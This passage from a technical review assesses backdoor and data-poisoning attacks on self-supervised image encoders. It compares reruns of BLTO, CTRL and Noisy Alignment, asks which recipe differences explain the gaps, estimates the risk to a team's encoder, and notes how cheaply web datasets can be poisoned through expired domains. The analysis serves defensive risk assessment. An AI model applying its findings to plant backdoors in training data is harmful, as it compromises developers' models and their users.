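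*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports similar results for three methods:

| Pretraining data | Downstream task | Victim's method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 30.1% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 32.1% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 28.3% | 4.7% |
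| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 53.3% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 60.7% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 55.7% | 14.3% |

Most triggered images went to a single wrong class, probably one close to the original target in feature space. The accuracies fit this pattern, since accuracy would be exactly 10% if every triggered image in a balanced ten-class task went to one class.

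When the downstream task doesn't include the target class, the attacker can't choose the outcome freely but might be able to predict it. Measuring ASR only for the original target would not reveal this, so an assessor should check which classes the triggered images are assigned to, as well as how many are assigned to one chosen class. If the trigger lowers accuracy, the assessor should also test it on a clean encoder, because it might simply make images harder to recognize. Sun and colleagues did not test BLTO in this setting.

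### Target photos from outside the pretraining data

In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues tested progressively larger mismatches. They pretrained on ImageNet-100 but took the attacker's photos of the target class from other datasets. They describe the experiment as a mismatch between pretraining and downstream data, so the downstream classifier evidently used the other dataset too. The first row gives their main results with matched data.

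| Target photos and downstream task | MoCo v2: clean accuracy | MoCo v2: ASR | SimSiam: clean accuracy | SimSiam: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (matched) | 68.3% | 84.8% | 66.5% | 97.1% |
| Other ImageNet classes | 61.1% | 77.1% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| STL-10 | 70.2% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.2% | 42.9% | 53.5% | 49.8% |

The decline is somewhat steeper after correcting for chance, which is about 1% in the first two rows and 10% in the last two. As a share of the gap between chance and 100%, the attack's success on MoCo v2 falls from 85% to 77%, 54% and 37%. On SimSiam, it falls from 97% to 84%, 47% and 44%.

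Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to features that suit the new data less well. The high accuracy on STL-10 is consistent with this, since 70% on ten classes is a weaker result than 68% on a hundred. Image quality may also matter for CIFAR-10, whose tiny photos are blurry when enlarged to ImageNet size.

The row with other ImageNet classes is also relevant to the mixed-data test. Those classes aren't in ImageNet-100, so the pretraining set had no clean photos of the target class, yet the ASR fell. Removing clean images of the target class is evidently not enough to strengthen every attack.

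The decline must come from a weaker link between the attacker's photos, the encoder's features and the downstream class, because Noisy Alignment uses a fixed patch and has no trigger to tune on the wrong data. BLTO relies on a similar link, so its attack success should also fall somewhat when the target photos come from another dataset.

The size of the loss doesn't carry over to BLTO. Its generator depends on the surrogate's features, which gives it an additional way to fail. But the loss might be smaller if BLTO's triggers resemble the target class strongly enough to work on clean encoders, as Chen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

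BLTO and Noisy Alignment were both tested with STL-10 as the downstream task, where BLTO lost nothing and Noisy Alignment lost 26 to 45 points. BLTO's poisoned trucks came from the victim's pretraining dataset, whereas Noisy Alignment's target photos came from outside it. The source of the poisoned photos may therefore matter more than the choice of downstream dataset, but this is weak evidence because the attacks and pretraining sets also differ.

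### Triggers tuned on another kind of image

Sun, Dai, Chen and their colleagues did not test BLTO on a victim poisoned with a trigger that the attacker had tuned on images of a different kind or resolution. The closest test is a control experiment in which Dai and colleagues applied BLTO triggers to clean encoders trained on other datasets. The table gives the range of Δ across the four methods, with Δ this time calculated from the encoders' feature vectors.

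| Encoder's training data | Trigger tuned on CIFAR-10 | Trigger tuned on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the trigger, poisoned | 0.074 to 0.132 | 0.110 to 0.239 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | – | 0.032 to 0.119 |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 0.017 to 0.024 | – |
| STL-10, clean | 0.011 to 0.044 | 0.012 to 0.107 |
| ImageNette, clean | 0.008 to 0.023 | 0.026 to 0.060 |

The trigger tuned on ImageNet-100 had 29% to 55% as much effect on clean CIFAR-10 encoders as on poisoned ImageNet-100 encoders trained with the same method. Some of what the generator learns therefore works across datasets without any poisoning. But Δ doesn't show whether the triggered images moved toward the target class. CIFAR-10 has no nautilus class, so they may have moved together in some other direction. The empty cells in the table are missing results for clean encoders trained on the trigger's own dataset, the control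 needed to settle the dispute over BLTO's clean-encoder rate.

Evidence from supervised learning is less encouraging for the attacker. According to *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), the published CIFAR-10 trigger for Narcissus doesn't transfer to other datasets, partly because its content belongs to a CIFAR-10 class. To attack CIFAR-100 and a traffic-sign dataset, the researchers had to make new triggers with surrogate models trained on CIFAR-10 plus images of the new target class. As in BLTO's mixed-data test, most of the attacker's data could differ from the victim's, but the target images still matched. BLTO's trigger wouldn't necessarily fail to transfer as Narcissus's did, because Narcissus's victims train on labels.

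A difference in resolution could itself hinder transfer. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 by averaging turns each 7 × 7 block of pixels into one. If a trigger changed each pixel in a block by 8 levels up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel, leaving a typical difference of 8/√49, or about 1 level. Smoother patterns would lose less. STL-10's photos are 96 × 96 pixels, but Sun and colleagues don't report whether they resized them before or after adding the trigger, so we can't tell from their test how much resizing weakens it.

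A direct test would change only the images on which the attacker tunes the generator, keeping the victim's dataset, the target photos and the downstream task fixed. A second test would also take the target photos from the attacker's dataset. Comparing the two, and measuring each trigger's success rate on a clean encoder, would show whether the generator or the poisoned photos limit transfer to unfamiliar data.

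## What independent reruns found under other training recipes

Developers who use the same method, network and dataset may still train with different recipes, which include the batch size, augmentations and number of epochs. An outside attacker can't see the recipe either. Two groups have rerun BLTO with recipes different from Sun and colleagues'. All three groups measured high success rates on CIFAR-10, but their rates on ImageNet-100 range from 31.6% to 99.82%.

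### Scores from three groups

| Dataset | Victim's method | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.27% | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 94.78% | 99.4% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 84.63% | 99.1% | 90.8–92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo or MoCo v2 | 81.92% | 99.1% | 90.8–92.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 96.45% | 51.0% | about 80% |
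| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 99.82% | 77.6% | about 80% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 98.58% | 31.6% | about 80% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | – | 45.1% | about 80% |

The 81.92% figure is for the original MoCo and rests on the assumption that the two tables in the BLTO paper were swapped. The ImageNet-100 figures in the last column are approximate because Dai and colleagues say only that the success rate was about 10% lower than on CIFAR-10 and fluctuated considerably during training.

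Each group had a stake in its comparison. Sun and colleagues proposed BLTO and wanted to show that it beats fixed triggers. Chen and colleagues proposed a rival attack, Noisy Alignment. Dai and colleagues had the least at stake in the ranking because they invented none of the six attacks they tested. However, they want to use backdoors as watermarks, so that a dataset's owner can plant triggered images and later check whether a suspect encoder responds to the trigger. Their proposal looks better if some attacks leave a reliable trace on every method.

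Noisy Alignment joins two photos into one poisoned image. One shows the target class, and the other shows something else, such as a panda, with a colored patch on it. Random crops often capture the patched panda in one view and the target object in the other, so training pulls their features together. Let u be the features of the target photo, scaled to length one, and v those of the patched panda. Splitting v into a part along u and a part v⊥ at right angles to it gives

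$$v = \alpha u + v_{\perp}, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_{\perp}\|^2}}$$

The similarity rises when α grows or v⊥ shrinks. Chen and colleagues call v⊥ noise because it contains the features that still identify the image as a panda. They argue that earlier attacks only increase α, while theirs also trains the encoder to discard those features.

Noisy Alignment's poisoned images are conspicuous. Dai and colleagues compared poisoned images with their originals using SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Noisy Alignment scored 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet-100, while BLTO scored 0.95 and 0.83.

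On ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues found that Noisy Alignment beat BLTO on three of the four methods. BLTO did better on BYOL, with 77.6% against 71.4%. But the two BYOL victims may not be comparable, because BLTO's had a clean accuracy of 72.1% and Noisy Alignment's had 79.2%. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracies were 81.3% and 89.9%. BLTO hardly changed clean accuracy in the other two groups' tests, so the BYOL encoders in this comparison probably differed in more than their poisoned images.

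### How the recipes differed

| | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned CIFAR-10 images | 500 (1%) | About 2,500 (5%) | 1% |
| Poisoned ImageNet-100 images | 1,300 (1%) | About 650 (0.5%) | Apparently 1% |
| Network | ResNet-18, or ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Training length | 800 epochs in a CIFAR-10 test with SimCLR | 300 epochs | 600 epochs |
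| Gaussian blur | Not by default | Yes, with probability 0.5 | Not stated |
| Classifier used for the success rate | Nearest-neighbor rule | Linear layer | Not stated |
| Clean accuracy of BLTO's ImageNet-100 victims | 71–78% | 66–72% | 33–51% |
| Trigger | One, tuned on SimSiam, for all methods | Reuse across methods not stated | Reuse across methods not stated |

Chen and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but 2,500 images are 5% of CIFAR-10's training set. They probably poisoned half of the target class each time, which is 2,500 of 5,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 650 of 1,300 on ImageNet-100. They describe a per-class rate of 50% in another experiment. If they did the same here, they poisoned five times as many images as Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 but half as many on ImageNet-100. Their BLTO scores are higher than the original ones on CIFAR-10 and lower on ImageNet-100, as expected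 if the number of poisoned images matters.

It is also unclear whether the reruns test transfer. Dai and colleagues describe BLTO's surrogate as having "the same architecture as the target CL model". They also use "architecture" for methods such as SimCLR and BYOL, so they may have tuned a new trigger with each victim's own method. In that case, their consistent CIFAR-10 results would show that the procedure works with all four methods, but not that a single trigger works across them. The results also don't test transfer to other networks, since every encoder was a ResNet-18.

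### The effect of the recipe on CTRL

CTRL shows how much the training recipe can change an attack's scores. Its trigger is a fixed frequency pattern, so differences in trigger tuning can't affect them. Four groups have tested CTRL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Test | Blur | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
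| Li and colleagues (original) | No | 85.3% (80.5%) | 61.9% (82.2%) | 74.9% (82.0%) |
| Sun and colleagues | No | 32.18% (89.84%) | 23.88% (91.28%) | 34.76% (90.25%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | 22.0% (72.4%) | 13.4% (84.1%) | 13.4% (72.9%) |
| Chen and colleagues | No | 81.1% (69.1%) | 67.9% (82.3%) | 68.5% (70.4%) |
| Dai and colleagues | Not stated | 97.9% (80.3%) | About 66% (84.9%) | 93.2% (80.4%) |

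Papers that test CTRL with SimCLR on the same dataset and network report success rates from 22.0% to 97.9%, so the dataset, method and network are not enough to predict how well the attack works.

Gaussian blur accounts for much of the range. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the success rate on SimCLR rose by 59 points. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, which weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. For an image N pixels wide, a blur of width σ multiplies a pattern of frequency k by roughly

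$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\omega^2\right), \qquad \omega = \frac{\pi k}{N}$$

Li and colleagues place CTRL's pattern at frequencies 15 and 31. If these refer to the full 32-pixel width of a CIFAR-10 image, a blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves about a third of the pattern at frequency 15 and only 1% or 2% at frequency 31. Chen and colleagues blur with probability one half and draw σ from 0.1 to 2. If the two views are blurred independently, both are unblurred only a quarter of the time, so the encoder has far fewer chances to learn the pattern by matching views.

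Blur may also explain why CTRL's success rate was only about 10% on MoCo v2 in the newest rerun. The standard MoCo v2 recipe includes blur, so if the rerun used each method's usual augmentations, MoCo v2 may have been the only method trained on blurred images. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 11.2% on MoCo v2 with blur and 40.1% without it. Dai and colleagues suggest instead that MoCo v2's momentum mechanism makes it less sensitive to CTRL's pattern, but BYOL also has a momentum copy, and CTRL reached about 66% on it.

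Blur can't explain the low CTRL scores in the BLTO paper, because the victim encoders there were trained without it. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to encoder quality. CTRL's original code trains encoders that reach about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while theirs reach about 90%, which they consider more realistic. The table provides some support for this explanation. Among the encoders known to have been trained without blur, theirs are the most accurate for all three methods, and CTRL does worst on them.

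However, those tests differed in more than accuracy. For example, the SimCLR temperature was 0.2 in the BLTO paper and 0.5 in the original recipe. The strength of the trigger at test time also has a large effect. When Li and colleagues raised it from 50 to 250 on a scale where their default is 100, without changing the poisoned training images, CTRL's success rate on SimCLR rose from 36% to 99%. A rerun that used 50 by mistake could therefore report a weak attack even if the encoder had learned the backdoor. There is little reason to suspect that Sun and colleagues deliberately ran CTRL badly, since Ting Wang co-wrote both papers.

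In the one direct test, BLTO resisted blur much better than CTRL. On the SimSiam victim where blur nearly eliminated CTRL's success, Sun and colleagues found that BLTO's success rate rose slightly, from 98.58% to 99.13%. Their attacker included blur when tuning the trigger, so the generator had learned to avoid patterns that blur removes. This is an advantage over a fixed high-frequency pattern, but the test doesn't show that BLTO resists augmentations the attacker didn't anticipate.

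### Batch size, learning rate and training length

Sun and colleagues also tested a trigger tuned on SimSiam with a batch size of 512 against a SimCLR victim on CIFAR-10, varying the victim's batch size and learning rate.

| Change to the victim's recipe | Clean accuracy | BLTO's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (batch size 512) | 90.10% | 91.27% |
| Batch size 256 | 86.05% | 90.88% |
| Batch size 1,024 | 90.85% | 89.39% |
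| Half the learning rate | 88.05% | 91.80% |
| Twice the learning rate | 88.76% | 92.54% |

The success rate stayed between 89% and 93%, even where clean accuracy fell by four points. This range is only slightly wider than the one Dai and colleagues found across four methods. But if BLTO's trigger works on most images even without poisoning, as Chen and colleagues reported, the success rate would stay high even if the training recipe considerably affected the backdoor. The same test on ImageNet-100 would be more informative, because the trigger appears to work much less often on clean encoders there.

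Longer training might also weaken a backdoor. CorruptEncoder's effectiveness declined late in training, as described earlier, and Chen and colleagues report a similar trend for CTRL, which also uses a fixed trigger. They conjecture that uniformity keeps pushing images apart late in training, which weakens the association between the trigger and the target class.

The evidence that attack success generally declines with longer training is mixed. Under CTRL's original recipe, its success rate on SimCLR stayed above 75% on CIFAR-10 as training increased from 600 to 1,000 epochs. Dai and colleagues found that BLTO's success rate on CIFAR-10 stabilized after about 500 epochs. In tests by different groups, BLTO's success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 99% after 300 epochs and 91% or 92% after 600 to 800, but the 300-epoch test also used by far the most poisoned images, so training length may not explain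 the difference.

### Inconsistent measurements in the newest rerun

Dai and colleagues report a second set of measurements that does not fit their success rates. In their watermark test, one version of Δ, the rise in output similarity that the trigger causes, uses only the predicted class. Two predictions then have a similarity of 1 if they name the same class and 0 if they don't. If the classifier assigns a share p_k of the triggered images to class k, their average similarity is about

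$$S' \approx \sum_k p_k^2 \;\ge\; \text{ASR}^2$$

A success rate of 91% implies a similarity of at least 0.83. Clean images spread evenly over CIFAR-10's nine other classes should have a similarity of about 0.11, so the two similarities should differ by at least 0.7. Dai and colleagues report differences of only 0.11 to 0.17 for BLTO. On ImageNet-100, a success rate of 80% should produce a difference above 0.6, but they report values from −0.20 to 0.02.

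They suggest that predicted classes may not capture how tightly the triggered images cluster. That can't explain the mismatch, because the success rate is also calculated from predicted classes. The watermark test may have used different classifiers or a very uneven set of images, or the calculation may contain an error. Noisy Alignment has the same problem as BLTO, with a success rate of nearly 100% on SimCLR but a difference of only 0.24. Until someone explains the mismatch, the ImageNet-100 success rate of about 80% deserves less confidence than a figure that agrees with the measurements reported alongside it.

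Δ calculated from feature vectors also doesn't completely separate poisoned encoders from clean ones. With the trigger tuned on ImageNet-100, a clean SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 showed a shift of 0.119, slightly more than the 0.110 shown by a poisoned MoCo v2 encoder trained on ImageNet-100. An owner who used this shift as proof that someone had trained on their images could accuse the wrong developer.

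The SSIM of 0.83 for BLTO on ImageNet-100 in this rerun could have come from a trigger within the original limit of 8/255. In a flat part of an image, a pattern that moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels has a variance of 64. With the usual constant of about 58.5 in the SSIM formula, the local score is 58.5/(58.5 + 64), or about 0.48. Images with large smooth areas can therefore have a fairly low SSIM even when the trigger stays within the limit.

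### Which differences could explain the ImageNet-100 gap

The original BLTO scores differ from those of Chen and colleagues by 45 points on SimCLR, 22 on BYOL and 67 on SimSiam. Retraining an encoder may change its score by a few points, but differences this large probably have other causes.

Chen and colleagues attribute BLTO's lower scores on ImageNet-100 to invisible triggers being sensitive to augmentation. This explanation is convincing for CTRL, but for BLTO the SimSiam test with blur is evidence against it, and the gap is largest on SimSiam. Blur could still matter in combination with another change, such as fewer poisoned images or a trigger tuned without blur, but it is unlikely to be the main cause on its own.

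A mismatch between the surrogate's method and the victim's is also an unlikely cause. If Chen and colleagues kept the default SimSiam surrogate, the SimSiam victim matched it but still had the lowest success rate of the four methods. If they tuned a new trigger for each method, there was no mismatch.

Encoder accuracy doesn't explain the differences in success rates between groups. The original ImageNet-100 victims were the most accurate and had the highest success rates, but those of Dai and colleagues were by far the least accurate and had success rates in between. Their MoCo v2 encoder classified only about a third of clean images correctly, so a high success rate on it is weak evidence about encoders that developers would want to use.

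A decline late in training can't explain why the group with the shortest stated training found the lowest success rates. Too little training is possible in principle but seems unlikely, because the encoders trained for 300 epochs reached 66% to 72% accuracy, so they had learned useful features, and the same training length was enough for success rates of about 99% on CIFAR-10.

The number of poisoned images is the strongest candidate explanation. In the test by Sun and colleagues, nearly every nautilus image carried a trigger, whereas 650 poisoned images would leave about half the target class clean. No one has published a test of this change for BLTO on ImageNet-100, but BLTO's success rate on CIFAR-10 increased with the poisoning rate. For CTRL on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, Li and colleagues found that raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 1% increased the success rate by 61.2 points. At 0.5%,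 the success rate was close to 50%.

Noisy Alignment's scores provide indirect support. Dai and colleagues measured close to 100% for the attack on ImageNet-100 with SimCLR and BYOL, while its inventors had reported only 64.8% and 71.4%. The inventors had no reason to run their own attack badly, so something in the later setup seems to have made ImageNet-100 encoders easier to backdoor in general. A higher poisoning rate would do that, and weaker encoders might also have contributed.

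SSL-Backdoor is an exception. It scored between 33.9% and 70.2% in the earlier paper but near chance in the later one, probably because of the size of its patch. Chen and colleagues enlarged the patch to 50 × 50 pixels on ImageNet-100, about 5% of a 224 × 224 image. Dai and colleagues kept the patch size fixed across datasets and attributed the failure to how little of a large image it covers.

Poisoning rate can't be the whole explanation, because BLTO's success rate was about 80% in one test and at least 96% in another, with the same target class (nautilus) and apparently the same poisoning rate. The two tests used different networks, but this probably explains little of the gap, since switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 changed the success rate by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10. The choice of network may matter more on ImageNet-100.

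The target class may matter more in the comparison with Chen and colleagues, who illustrate their ImageNet-100 attacks with carbonara. In earlier tests with a fixed patch, success varied widely between target classes, and a nautilus shell may be easier to imitate with faint changes than a plate of pasta. Chen and colleagues' trigger generator may also have worked less well on ImageNet-100 than the original. A poor generator would lower the scores on all four methods, and without testing the original generator on the same encoders, it would be hard to tell whether low scores came from the generator or from a resistant recipe.

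The choice of classifier also remains a possible explanation. A linear layer and a nearest-neighbor rule can assign the same feature vector to different classes, especially when triggered images lie between two clusters. The linear layer did not prevent the attack on the CIFAR-10 victims, but 100 classes create many more boundaries where the two rules can differ. This explanation is the easiest to check because testers can fit both classifiers to the same frozen encoder without retraining it.

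## Estimating the risk to an encoder whose training the attacker cannot see

Most encoders that an assessor has to judge differ in several ways from those in any published test, so no single published success rate can serve as a forecast. Published rates can still inform an estimate, but it will usually be a wide range, which the assessor can narrow by running a test.

### From published results to an estimate

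An assessor can work through five steps in order:

1. List every way in which the victim differs from the tested setups, including its method, network, pretraining images, augmentations, training length and downstream task. An unknown detail counts as a difference.
2. Collect the nearest published results, including the low ones. If three groups attacked the same method on the same dataset, all three scores belong in the estimate.
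3. Separate the clean-encoder rate from the gain due to poisoning.
4. Widen the range to allow for untested differences, but don't move its starting point.
5. Test the encoder, or a smaller copy of it, with a trigger fixed in advance.

Separating the two rates shows how much a team would gain by keeping poisoned images out. Let c be the clean-encoder rate, A the attack success rate after poisoning, and p the probability that enough poisoned images get into the training set. The expected share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the target class is

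$$(1-p)\,c + p\,A = c + p\,(A-c)$$

Suppose p is 10%, and take the MoCo v2 rates that the Noisy Alignment paper implies under the subtraction reading. The expected share is 86.0 + 0.1 × 13.1, or about 87%, on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 + 0.1 × 34.0, or about 15%, on ImageNet-100. The average doesn't show how high the share is in the bad case, so a report to the team should give p, c and A separately.

Untested differences are a reason for less confidence in a published success rate, but they don't show how to adjust it. The measured changes have gone both ways. BLTO usually scored higher on SimCLR and BYOL than on SimSiam, where the attacker had tuned the trigger, and lower on a vision transformer than on a ResNet. Deducting something for each untested difference can also create false reassurance, since five assumed reductions of 30% each would turn a success rate of 96% into 16%.

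For the final step, the tester should save the trigger before training both the poisoned encoder and its clean control. The choice of surrogates also matters. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testers can't cover every possible attack and should pick surrogates both similar and dissimilar to the model under test. They recommend more than two, preferably five or more. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks relate the same set of inputs to one another. They suggest cutoffs of about 0.55 for "similar" and 0.35 for "dissimilar", based on convolutional networks. They report no experiments testing the proposal, and it concerns adversarial perturbations, so for backdoors it is only a sensible way to get variety.

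A failed attack in such a test is weaker evidence than it looks. If n independently made triggers all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar triggers that would succeed is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of five tested triggers works on the encoder, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of triggers that would work is 45%. Lowering that limit below 10% takes 29 triggers, all of which must fail. Testing each trigger on thousands of images doesn't lower the limit, because it only measures that trigger's success rate more precisely. The calculation also assumes that the tested triggers are a random sample of those attackers would make, which favors the defender.

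### Whether success on the surrogate predicts success elsewhere

An attacker or a tester can measure how well a trigger works on the surrogate's own method. If that score predicted success on other methods, it would be an easy way to estimate transfer. The nine results in which Sun and colleagues varied both the surrogate and the victim allow a rough check.

| Surrogate | ASR on its own method | Average ASR on the other two methods |
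|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.5% | 83.1% |
| SimSiam | 84.6% | 93.0% |
| BYOL | 76.4% | 73.0% |

The SimCLR trigger did best on its own method, but the SimSiam trigger did best on other methods, by about 10 points. BYOL came last on both measures. A low score on the surrogate's own method may predict poor transfer, but the same surrogate would come last on both measures a third of the time even if the rankings were unrelated. The correlation between the two scores is 0.55, and three unrelated pairs of normally distributed numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 63% of the time. With only three surrogates, the table can't establish whether a trigger's score on its own method helps predict its transfer.

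Much more data is available on adversarial perturbations. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, ran 14 attack variants on 20 convolutional networks and tested the resulting images on the other networks. Success on the source network, the one used to create the images, averaged 87% and varied little between networks. Average success on other networks ranged from 46% to 94% depending on the attack, so transfer varied widely even though success on the source networks was nearly equal. Ten of the 14 variants averaged above 87% on other networks, which is odd and may mean that the two rates were counted differently.

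Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree to forecast the success of transferred attacks from the similarity of the two networks and their numbers of layers. For targeted black-box attacks, which don't use a network's internal gradients, 96% of the forecasts were within one percentage point. The tree also did well on the Carlini-Wagner attacks, a family that searches for very small perturbations. It failed on white-box attacks, which do use the gradients. For all untargeted attacks pooled, its squared error was 25% larger than that of guessing the average.

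Even the accurate forecasts may not hold for a new network. Twenty networks form 380 ordered pairs, and Klause and Bunzel held out a random fifth of the data for evaluation. Nearly every network in the evaluation set would therefore also appear in the training data, and the tree's predictions could partly depend on identifying it by its layer count. An assessor with an unfamiliar encoder needs a predictor tested on networks excluded from its training data. BLTO also tunes its trigger with a surrogate's gradients, which makes it more like the attacks on which the tree failed.

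Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a predictor with a clearer rationale. Let ℓ be the victim's loss on an image and ℓ̂ the surrogate's. The gradient of a loss is the direction of pixel changes that raises it fastest. An attacker who moves the image a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell\|_2\,\cos\varphi$$

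where φ is the angle between the two gradients. Transfer thus depends on how sensitive the victim is (the length of its gradient) and how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with the victim's. If cos φ is 0.3, the perturbation has 30% of the effect of an equally large one made on the victim itself. A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker retrains it on different data, since a perturbation that exploits an accident of one training run is unlikely to work elsewhere.

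An assessor with access to the encoder can compute the victim's gradient, which the attacker can't. To adapt the measure, the assessor could define the loss so that it rises as an image's features approach the target class, then compare the clean victim with several surrogates. This might help predict the clean-encoder rate, but it wouldn't predict the gain from poisoning, because the formula holds the victim's weights fixed and a backdoor works by changing them. Demontis and colleagues extended the approach to poisoned training data, but for attacks that lower overall accuracy, and their experiments used handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. None of the work discussed here validates it for backdoored encoders.

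### A vision transformer trained on a million web images

Suppose a team pretrains a vision transformer on a million web images, using a self-supervised method that no published attack has been tested on. The team wants to know how likely an optimized trigger is to work.

The attacker would need 10,000 poisoned images at the BLTO paper's rate (1%) or 5,000 at the Noisy Alignment paper's rate (0.5%). For BLTO, all 10,000 must show the target class. The table assumes that the team's data also contain 1,000 clean images of that class.

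| Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target-class images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 33% |

A poisoning rate of 1% therefore means something different for the team's dataset than in the published tests. Sun and colleagues poisoned 500 images on CIFAR-10, which was 1% of the dataset and 10% of the trucks. In the team's dataset, 500 images would be only 0.05% of the data but a third of the target class. That is probably too few if success depends on the share of the whole dataset, but it could be enough if the number of images or the share of the class matters more. The published experiments don't separate the effects of these quantities.

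In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues tested fewer poisoned images, though with a fixed patch. They report a success rate above 50% at 0.2% poisoning, or about 260 images if the test used their default dataset, ImageNet-100. They also tried PatchSearch, a filter that looks for images with trigger patches. On MoCo it removed 46.3% of the poisoned images, yet the attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time. The filter discarded 38,710 images in total, less than 1% of them poisoned. The roughly 350 poisoned images left made up about 0.4% of the smaller dataset, so this result doesn't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset either.

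Whether an attacker could place thousands of images depends on how the team collects its data. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. Someone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later downloads contain. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that $1,000 would have bought domains hosting at least 0.10% of the images in COYO-700M (about 747,000) and at least 0.05% of those in LAION-400M (about 204,000). A random sample of a million images would contain about 1,000 of these if drawn from COYO-700M and about 500 if drawn from LAION-400M, while 1% poisoning would require 10,000.

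An attacker with more than $1,000, however, might have approached the poisoning rates in the backdoor papers, because expired domains hosted 1.51% of COYO-700M and 0.71% of LAION-400M. According to the same paper, existing poisoning attacks often need only 0.01% of the data, which would be 100 of the team's images, but the paper predates BLTO and doesn't show that BLTO would work at that rate. Domain ownership and prices also change, so the team should check its own list of addresses instead of relying on figures from 2023. If the million images come from a few sites that accept uploads, one person might supply far more than 0.1%. Removing near-duplicates and low-quality pictures would reduce the risk if the filters catch the attacker's images.

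The closest results for BLTO are attack success rates of 82.66% on the small transformer trained on ImageNet-100 and more than 94% on the DINO transformer, though the DINO result may not involve transfer. The DINO encoder was trained on the full ImageNet dataset, which is similar in size to the team's training set. On ResNets trained on ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues found success rates of about 80%, and the other two groups found rates from 31.6% to 99.82%.

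| If the team's method | Success rates that the evidence allows at 0.5% to 1% poisoning |
|---|---|
| Matches views of an image | About 30% to nearly 100%, starting from about 80% |
| Reconstructs hidden parts of an image | From the clean-encoder rate to nearly 100% |

The lower row has no starting point because the tests of such methods described earlier used only fixed triggers, and their results ranged from a gain of a few points to a success rate of almost 99%. If the attacker can place only 500 to 1,000 images, the success rate could be as low as it is on a clean encoder, and the evidence sets no useful upper limit.

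The range in the upper row is wide mostly because groups disagree. Two groups' scores for SimSiam on ImageNet-100 differ by 67 points, so even an encoder that closely resembled the published tests could have a range that wide. Resolving that disagreement would help the team more than another high score on a new network.

These are raw success rates. BLTO's gain from poisoning on ImageNet-100 could be anywhere from 23 to more than 95 points, depending on whose success rates and clean-encoder rates apply. The team can resolve part of this uncertainty with little effort by measuring the clean-encoder rate on its own setup.

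### Whether published rates overstate or understate the risk

BLTO's default tests may overstate the risk because the attacker has the victim's training images and knows that the downstream task includes the target class. The attacker also poisons a larger share of the data than a cheap attack on a web dataset would reach.

*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar et al., 2025) measured how much similar advantages help adversarial perturbations. When the attacker's models and the victims shared ImageNet's training data and 1,000 classes, perturbations lowered the victims' accuracy by 58% to 72%. When comparable groups of attacker's models instead learned 14 or 24 classes from separately collected photos, the drops were 40% to 61%. The attacker did better in the shared setting in every comparison, by 4 to 17 points. Because the data and the number of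 classes changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It also measured any loss of accuracy, which is easier to cause than a particular wrong answer.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that the real-world risk from transfer is far lower than researchers commonly believe. In earlier studies, about 30% to 70% of adversarial images made on one model also fooled another. But an attacker who wants to pass an airport's face recognition system has only one try, and may not risk it even with an 80% chance of success. The argument is persuasive for attackers who would face serious consequences if they failed, but an operator would hardly accept an 80% chance of a breach because a careful attacker might want better odds.

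Many attackers can also afford to fail. Someone who posts poisoned images publicly may reach several developers and need only one success. If the backdoor takes hold in each of five independent victims with a probability of 30%, the chance that it works on at least one is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

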